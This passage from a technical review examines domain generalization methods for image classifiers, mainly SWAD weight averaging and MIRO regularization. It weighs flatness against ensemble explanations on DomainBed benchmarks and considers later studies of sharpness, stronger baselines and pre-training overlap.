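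This guess lends considerable support to the ensemble account, because diversity has no role in Theorem 1. But the drop from 66.9% to 65.5% when SAM is added to SWAD is weaker evidence than it looks. About two thirds of it comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM does badly even without SWAD (43.3%, against 46.1% for published ERM), and there is no drop on DomainNet. Cha and colleagues also ran the combination with default settings, without a new search.

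The next table puts the five-dataset averages together. The first ensemble comes from Arpit and colleagues, and the second from Ramé and colleagues.

| Method | Averages | Trains for flatness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, SWAD team's runs | nothing | no | 64.2 |
| SAM | nothing | yes | 64.5 |
| Moving average | weights, one run | no | 66.5 |
| SWAD | weights, one run | no | 66.9 |
| SWAD with SAM | weights, one run | yes | 65.5 |
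| Ensemble of 6 networks | predictions | no | 66.8 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | predictions | no | 67.1 |
| DiWA, 60 runs, without the last-layer step | weights, separate runs | no | 67.1 |

The ensemble rows are the most informative, because averaging predictions leaves each network at its own minimum, however sharp, yet performs about as well as SWAD. Training for flatness without averaging improves accuracy little. These results favour the ensemble account as the main explanation of SWAD's gains on DomainBed. Flatness may also contribute, since averaging weights usually changes both flatness and variance, and nobody has changed one while holding the other fixed.

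### Where averaging fails

If the ensemble account is right, averaging should not help under correlation shift, and Ramé and colleagues checked this on ColoredMNIST. In this dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation between colour and label varies in strength across domains, and in one domain it is reversed. A network trained on the other two domains learns to rely on colour and is only about 10% accurate on the reversed one, far worse than guessing between the two labels. Averaging several such networks gives another network that relies on colour.

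Across the three domains, ERM scored 51.7%, the moving average 50.3% and DiWA with 20 runs 50.8%. When the experimenters used the test domain to choose settings, invariant risk minimization reached 67.7%, while the moving average stayed at 50.4%. Choosing settings this way doesn't make a fair benchmark, but the results show that a different training objective can overcome the false cue while averaging can't.

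This result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. Cha and colleagues assume in their proof that the same rule assigns the labels in every domain, so their theorem doesn't cover correlation shift either.

### Later studies of flatness

The wider claim that flat minima generalize better has also lost support. One difficulty is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the minimum look much sharper. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses "adaptive" sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size.

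They examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images with captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. On shifted test sets such as ImageNet-R, the flatter versions consistently made more errors. Among 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

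The CLIP result may have little to do with flatness. A high learning rate leads to flatter minima, but it also moves the network further from CLIP's original features, which work well on unfamiliar images. SWAD uses the same learning rate as the ERM run it starts from, so this confound doesn't directly apply to it. The study undermines flatness as a general guide to accuracy under shift, but it doesn't test whether averaging helps by finding flatter minima. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reviewed work on both sides and concluded that the relationship was still unclear.

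In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis argue that sharpness partly reflects what a network has to learn. When they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, the minima became sharper as the rings moved closer together, although every network classified the test points perfectly. In larger image classifiers, standard training aids such as data augmentation, and even SAM, often led to both sharper minima and better accuracy, including on corrupted images. Among networks trained without these aids, however, flatter minima went with a smaller gap between training and test performance.

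In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data. They measured the size of the low-loss region around each network, using only the small dataset's loss. Networks trained on more data had much smaller regions, so they were sharper by this measure, yet they classified new pictures far better. Training on the small dataset never found these sharper networks. The experiments did not involve new domains, but something similar may hold there. Weights that also work for sketches could lie in a small low-loss region when the loss is measured on photos, paintings and cartoons.

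*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (October 2026) used SAM to test whether flatness causes generalization in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Flatness was not necessary for learning the rule and did not reliably cause it, but seeking flatness made the network learn the rule sooner.

Other researchers still look for flat minima but define flatness differently. In *DGSAM*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the average loss can be flat even when the losses in single domains are steep. For example, if a small change to the weights raises the loss on photos from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers it on paintings from 0.3 to 0.1, the average stays at 0.3, so the landscape looks flat in that direction although neither domain's loss is. Before each update, their method changes the weights to increase the loss on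 one training domain after another, which exposes steepness that the average hides.

DGSAM scored 67.2%, compared with 64.5% for SAM. On DomainNet, it also reduced the average sharpness in the five training domains from 4.79 to 2.98, and in the unseen domain from 70.59 to 42.46. These results are the best recent evidence that some form of flatness matters under domain shift. But with either method, the unseen domain was still about fourteen times as sharp as the average training domain, so a minimum that is flat on the training domains can be steep on a new one.

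Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, argue that too much flatness can do harm when domains disagree. For a network with a single weight, their estimate of the avoidable loss on new domains reduces to

s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2

where h is the curvature at the minimum, K the number of training domains, s² the variance of the loss's slope from domain to domain, and σ² the variance of random disturbances to the weight. With the invented values K = 3, s² = 0.06 and σ² = 0.02, a curvature of 1 gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A sharp minimum with h = 10 gives 0.101, and so does a very flat one with h = 0.1. In a very flat valley, a small disagreement about the slope puts the domains' lowest points far apart.

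Their method based on this idea averaged 78.9% on the five datasets, compared with 76.2% for SAM and 75.5% for ERM, all with a larger network pre-trained as part of CLIP. They acknowledge that the formula motivated the method but that they have not proved the method reduces either term.

### How researchers use SWAD

SWAD has become a standard baseline and is often added to other methods, whatever the reason for its gains. Ramé and colleagues used its narrower ranges of training settings for DiWA because these ranges keep separate runs similar enough to average. Song and colleagues added SWAD to DGSAM and raised its score from 67.2% to 67.8%, so training for flatness and averaging can complement each other. They also call SWAD an ensemble from a single run and say that comparing it directly with DGSAM is not entirely fair. Ballas and Diou, by contrast, list SWAD among the flatness methods.

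*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) tests SWAD in domain adaptation, where unlabelled images from the target domain are available. On four pairs of OfficeHome domains, SWAD improved on the baseline by 1.2 pp and the paper's own smoothing method by 2.4 pp. This version of SWAD apparently averaged weights only every 400 iterations, so the experiment was hardly a test of dense averaging. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to training language models for reasoning, cites SWAD as an example of flat minima in domain generalization. NAVER AI Lab returned to combining the weights of several models in the 2024 paper *Model Stock*.

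## MIRO: keeping features close to a pre-trained model

SWAD keeps the ERM loss, while MIRO (mutual information regularization with oracle) adds a term to it that penalizes features for moving away from their pre-trained values.

Methods such as CORAL learn features that the training domains share, but you can't tell from photos, paintings and cartoons which of their shared features will also hold for sketches. Cha and colleagues instead try to make the network's features resemble those of an oracle, a hypothetical model that works on every possible domain. Since no oracle is available, they approximate it with a pre-trained model, assuming that a large, varied dataset such as ImageNet contains information about many domains. This needs no extra data on DomainBed, because every run already starts from an ImageNet network. MIRO doesn't use domain labels either, so it also applies when there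 is only one training domain.

### From mutual information to a loss

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If Z* stands for the oracle's features and Z for the network's, the goal is to

maximize I(Z*; Z) while keeping the training loss within ε of its minimum

Mutual information is hard to compute, so Cha and colleagues use a lower bound. It involves a probability model q that guesses the oracle's features from the network's:

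I(Z*; Z) ≥ E[log q(Z* | Z)] + H(Z*)

Better guesses raise the bound. H(Z*), the entropy of the oracle's features, doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The next step replaces the oracle's features with Z⁰, those of the pre-trained model:

I(Z*; Z) ≥ E[log q(Z⁰ | Z)] − C·d + H(Z*)

Here C is a constant and d is the largest distance between the oracle's and the pre-trained model's features on any image. The bound is useful only if d is small, and nobody can measure d without an oracle. Distance is also a poor measure of how much information the features share. If one model's features were the other's multiplied by −1, each could be computed exactly from the other, yet they could be far apart. So the derivation explains where the loss comes from, but it doesn't show that a given pre-trained model is a good substitute for the oracle.

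For q, Cha and colleagues choose a normal distribution with a separate variance for each feature. This gives the loss

ERM loss + λ · average of Σⱼ [ log vⱼ + (zⱼ⁰ − zⱼ)² / vⱼ ]

where zⱼ is the network's j-th feature for a picture, zⱼ⁰ is the same feature in a frozen copy of the pre-trained model, and vⱼ is the variance. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the experimenters choose it from 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

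Two more small networks, or encoders, could compute the mean and variance of q from the features. Cha and colleagues instead use the network's own feature as the mean and, for the variance, one learned number per feature that is the same for all pictures. With these choices, MIRO penalizes a weighted distance between the network's features and the pre-trained model's, and learns the weights during training. More complicated encoders took more computation and didn't improve accuracy.

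Suppose the mean squared difference between a feature and its pre-trained value is 0.25. Its penalty is ln v + 0.25/v, where v is the variance. A variance of 0.1 gives 0.20, a variance of 1 gives 0.25, and the lowest value, −0.39, is at v = 0.25. The penalty is always lowest when the variance equals the mean squared difference, so a feature that has hardly moved, with a mean squared difference of 0.01, gets a variance of 0.01. With these variances, another 0.01 of squared difference adds 0.04 to the first feature's penalty and 1 to the second's. The network can therefore keep changing the features that must change for the classification task, while the others stay close to where they started.

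The penalty applies to the outputs of five parts of a ResNet-50, its first layers and each of its four main blocks. Cha and colleagues argue against using only the last block because its features contain much that matters only for the pre-training task. The learned variances fit this view, since on every dataset they were small in the early layers and larger towards the output. The network therefore kept its general visual features and changed the more task-specific ones.

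### A test of the stand-in

Cha and colleagues tested the assumption about pre-trained models on PACS. They built a substitute oracle by training a network on all four domains, including the one held out from the other networks. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 97.2% validation accuracy, and the larger RegNetY-16GF reached 98.4%. They then estimated the mutual information between the substitute's features and those of various other networks.

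Pre-trained networks shared more information than random ones, and the RegNet, pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, shared more than the ImageNet ResNet. Ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced the information the RegNet shared. MIRO networks shared the most with both the ResNet and RegNet architectures. They also had the highest out-of-domain accuracy, followed by ERM from pre-trained weights and then ERM from random weights. For the ResNet-50, the accuracies were 85.4%, 84.2% and 51.6%, respectively.

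This supports the idea that fine-tuning can destroy useful features and that MIRO protects them. But the substitute was trained on only four styles of picture, not every possible domain. Given its accuracy on such a small dataset, it probably also started from pre-trained weights. If so, a network that stays near those weights would resemble it for that reason alone. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is not guaranteed to correspond to accuracy.

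### Results on DomainBed

The table shows out-of-domain accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The ERM column contains the team's own runs.

| Dataset | ERM | MIRO | SWAD | MIRO with SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 79.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
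| Average | 64.2 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.1 |

MIRO alone improves on ERM by 1.7 pp, compared with 2.7 pp for SWAD. It trails SWAD by 2.7 pp on PACS, where a few older methods also beat it, and it barely improves on ERM on DomainNet. Combining MIRO with SWAD works better than either method alone on all five datasets, so their benefits don't fully overlap.

Other ways of staying close to a pre-trained model did worse than MIRO. L²-SP, which penalizes changes to the weights rather than the features, averaged 63.6%, below ERM. Learning without Forgetting, a method for teaching networks new tasks without losing old ones, came closest with 64.5%.

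Cha and colleagues also tested MIRO on Camelyon17, a breast cancer detection task that uses microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. A network pre-trained on ImageNet should be a poor stand-in here, because these images look nothing like ImageNet's. MIRO still raised average accuracy slightly, from 94.9% to 95.6%, so the penalty at least did no harm.

### Do the gains grow with pre-training?

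The gains were much larger with networks pre-trained on more data. SWAG, the method used to train the Instagram network, learns from hashtags as CLIP does from captions. MoCo v3 learns from ImageNet without labels. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a different design from the ResNet.

| Pre-training | Network | Pictures | ERM | MIRO | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 64.2 | 65.9 | 1.7 |
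| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 63.7 | 65.0 | 1.3 |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 400 million | 44.9 | 61.2 | 16.3 |
| CLIP | ViT-B | 400 million | 61.1 | 73.7 | 12.6 |
| SWAG | RegNetY-16GF | 3.6 billion | 68.0 | 74.1 | 6.1 |

Adding SWAD to MIRO on the RegNet brought the average to 77.3%, the best result in the paper. Cha and colleagues conclude that MIRO's benefit grows with the scale of pre-training.

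The paper's results only partly support this. The RegNet was pre-trained on nine times as many images as CLIP but gained at most half as much. The two largest gains occur where ERM does worst, which suggests that MIRO's gain depends mainly on how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does. More pre-training data also didn't always produce a better final network. With MIRO, the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 4.7 pp lower than the ImageNet ResNet-50.

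MIRO's gain with RegNet is also smaller against a better ERM baseline. Arpit and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained RegNet with plain ERM and got 70.6%, compared with the 68.0% Cha and colleagues reported. This cuts MIRO's gain from 6.1 to 3.5 pp overall, and from 5.3 to 0.7 pp on DomainNet. The 3.5 pp figure is a rough estimate, because MIRO might have improved with better settings too. Cha and colleagues tuned only λ in their RegNet runs and halved the batch size to fit the network into memory.

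Arpit and colleagues' moving average of the weights reached 75.6% on the RegNet, 1.5 pp above MIRO alone. As with MIRO, its gain over ERM grew with larger-scale pre-training, from 2.5 pp on a ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet to 3.9 pp on a similar-sized network pre-trained on a billion images and 5.0 pp on the RegNet.

There is stronger evidence that the larger models are better stand-ins. When Cha and colleagues increased λ, accuracy on cartoons and sketches tended to fall with the ImageNet network but rose with CLIP and SWAG. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's lack of drawings and paintings.

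### A stronger baseline

*ERM++* tests how much methods like MIRO add once ordinary training is done well. It chooses the length of training automatically, then trains again with the validation images included. It also first trains the last layer alone, averages the weights, and starts from an ImageNet network pre-trained with stronger augmentation. With a ResNet-50, it reached 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for MIRO with SWAD.

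The better starting network accounts for much of the difference. With the standard network, ERM++ scored 67.6%, slightly below MIRO with SWAD. Adding MIRO to the full ERM++ recipe raised the average by 0.5 pp to 69.4%, compared with the 1.7 pp MIRO had added to plain ERM. The gain came from OfficeHome (1.6 pp) and TerraIncognita (2.2 pp), while accuracy on PACS fell by 1.0 pp.

With a ViT-B pre-trained with CLIP, ERM++ scored 76.9%, compared with MIRO's 73.7% from the same starting point. Its headline score of 78.6% used a different pre-trained model, DINOv2, so it can't be fairly compared with MIRO's. But for transformers, ERM++ also freezes everything except the attention layers (the parts that combine information from different areas of a picture), so most of the pre-trained weights can't change. Its success is evidence that preserving the pre-trained model works and that MIRO's particular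 loss is unnecessary.

### What the pre-trained model already knew

If a large pre-trained model has already learned to recognise sketches of dogs, sketches are hardly an unseen domain. *ERM++* looked for copies of benchmark pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures similar in size to CLIP's training set. It checked 200 random pictures from each dataset and found duplicates of 8% of those from OfficeHome, 9% from PACS, 7.5% from DomainNet and none from VLCS or TerraIncognita.

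They also measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, where the model matches each picture to the class names without any fine-tuning. It scored 96.1% on PACS, 82.3% on OfficeHome, 82.4% on VLCS and 57.7% on DomainNet. After fine-tuning with MIRO, it scored 95.6%, 82.5%, 82.2% and 54.0%. MIRO made little difference on the first three datasets and lowered accuracy by 3.7 pp on DomainNet. It helped substantially only on TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 54.3%. Most of MIRO's 12.6 pp gain over ERM therefore comes from avoiding the damage that ERM fine-tuning does to CLIP, rather than from a new ability to handle unfamiliar domains.

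Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on ERM++, examined this more systematically in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). They used a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M itself, from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

They first tested whether accuracy depends on having similar pictures in the pre-training data. They found the nearest neighbour of each test picture in LAION-400M, and the similarity between the two predicted accuracy only weakly. On PACS, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher for pictures with a close neighbour than for the rest, although on TerraIncognita the difference was 17.7 points.

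A second measure, the alignment score, predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better. It is the cosine similarity between the pre-trained model's representation of a picture and its representation of a phrase containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". The score measures how well the model already connects the picture with its label, whatever the reason. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from almost zero at low scores to nearly perfect at high ones.

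Teterwak and colleagues then used the score to split the five DomainBed datasets. They discarded pictures scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, because these often contained the label as written text. The first rule removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet, while the second removed almost nothing. They called the remaining pictures "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below. They chose 0.21 by eye, where accuracy began to climb. They trained every method on the full training domains and split only the test pictures.

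The table gives five-dataset averages in percent. The last row is for a network that also trained on pictures from the test domain.

| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| Moving average | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
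| MIRO with moving average | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO's gain over ERM falls from 10.6 pp on well-matched pictures to 5.4 pp on poorly matched ones, so it keeps about half its benefit where the pre-trained model is of limited use. SWAD's gain falls from 7.5 to 4.1 pp, and the gain from combining the two falls from 12.5 to 8.3 pp. MIRO's results on poorly matched pictures vary by dataset. It gained 13.7 pp on OfficeHome and 7.8 pp on PACS, but only 2.0 pp on TerraIncognita, and it lost 2.7 pp on VLCS.

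Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pre-trained features and fail to learn new general ones. This is convincing for the well-matched pictures, where zero-shot OpenCLIP beats MIRO on every dataset except TerraIncognita, though by only 0.1 percentage points on OfficeHome.

Results on the poorly matched pictures are harder to interpret because many of these pictures are difficult. They tend to show small objects or several things at once, and some still have wrong labels. In the range from 0.15 to 0.20, 12% of labels were wrong for OfficeHome and 23% for TerraIncognita. Even the network trained on all domains drops to 75.8%. It is still 20.5 percentage points ahead of MIRO with SWAD, but TerraIncognita accounts for about 60% of that lead. On OfficeHome, the two are only 2.9 percentage points apart.

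The comparison between SWAD and the moving average may understate how well SWAD can perform. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that SWAD does worse on poorly matched pictures because it chooses its averaging interval on the training domains. But they list a tolerance of 6 for SWAD, while its inventors used 1.2 or 1.3. With a threshold that loose, the rule for ending the average would rarely apply.

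### Later uses of MIRO

Teterwak and colleagues ran their experiments on a slightly modified version of MIRO's code and used MIRO as a baseline, as does *ERM++*. *DGM-DR* (Matsun, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) applied MIRO's loss to grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its four domains were datasets from different regions and cameras, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 stood in for the oracle.

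The abstract reports a lead of 5.25 pp over the previous best method, DRGen. DRGen originally used data from the test domain to choose its model, and it scored only 62.4% when Matsun and colleagues re-ran it without doing so. The gain over plain ERM was smaller. With five grades of disease, ERM averaged 67.0%, MIRO's loss 67.6%, and MIRO's loss with SWAD 67.9%. MIRO's loss beat ERM on two datasets and did worse on the other two. When the task was only to detect the disease, ERM scored higher, 83.6% to 80.0%, in a single run.

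Using larger pre-trained models in place of the oracle didn't help on this task. CLIP's ViT reached 66.3% and the Instagram RegNet 66.5%, both below the ImageNet ResNet-50, although these were also single runs and the RegNet used a smaller batch. Presumably, few web images show retinas, so pre-training on more of them need not bring the model closer to the oracle.

Byeongho Heo of NAVER AI Lab worked on a related method, Lipsum-FT, for models like CLIP. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet's real photographs raised accuracy there from 82.5% to 88.5% but lowered it on sketches from 56.9% to 50.6%. Lipsum-FT penalizes changes in how strongly the model matches a picture to random strings of text, and they report that it is more accurate under distribution shift than earlier fine-tuning methods. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*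 (2023) uses Lipsum-FT as one baseline for another method, CaRot, which beat the best existing methods by an average of 1.51 percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet.
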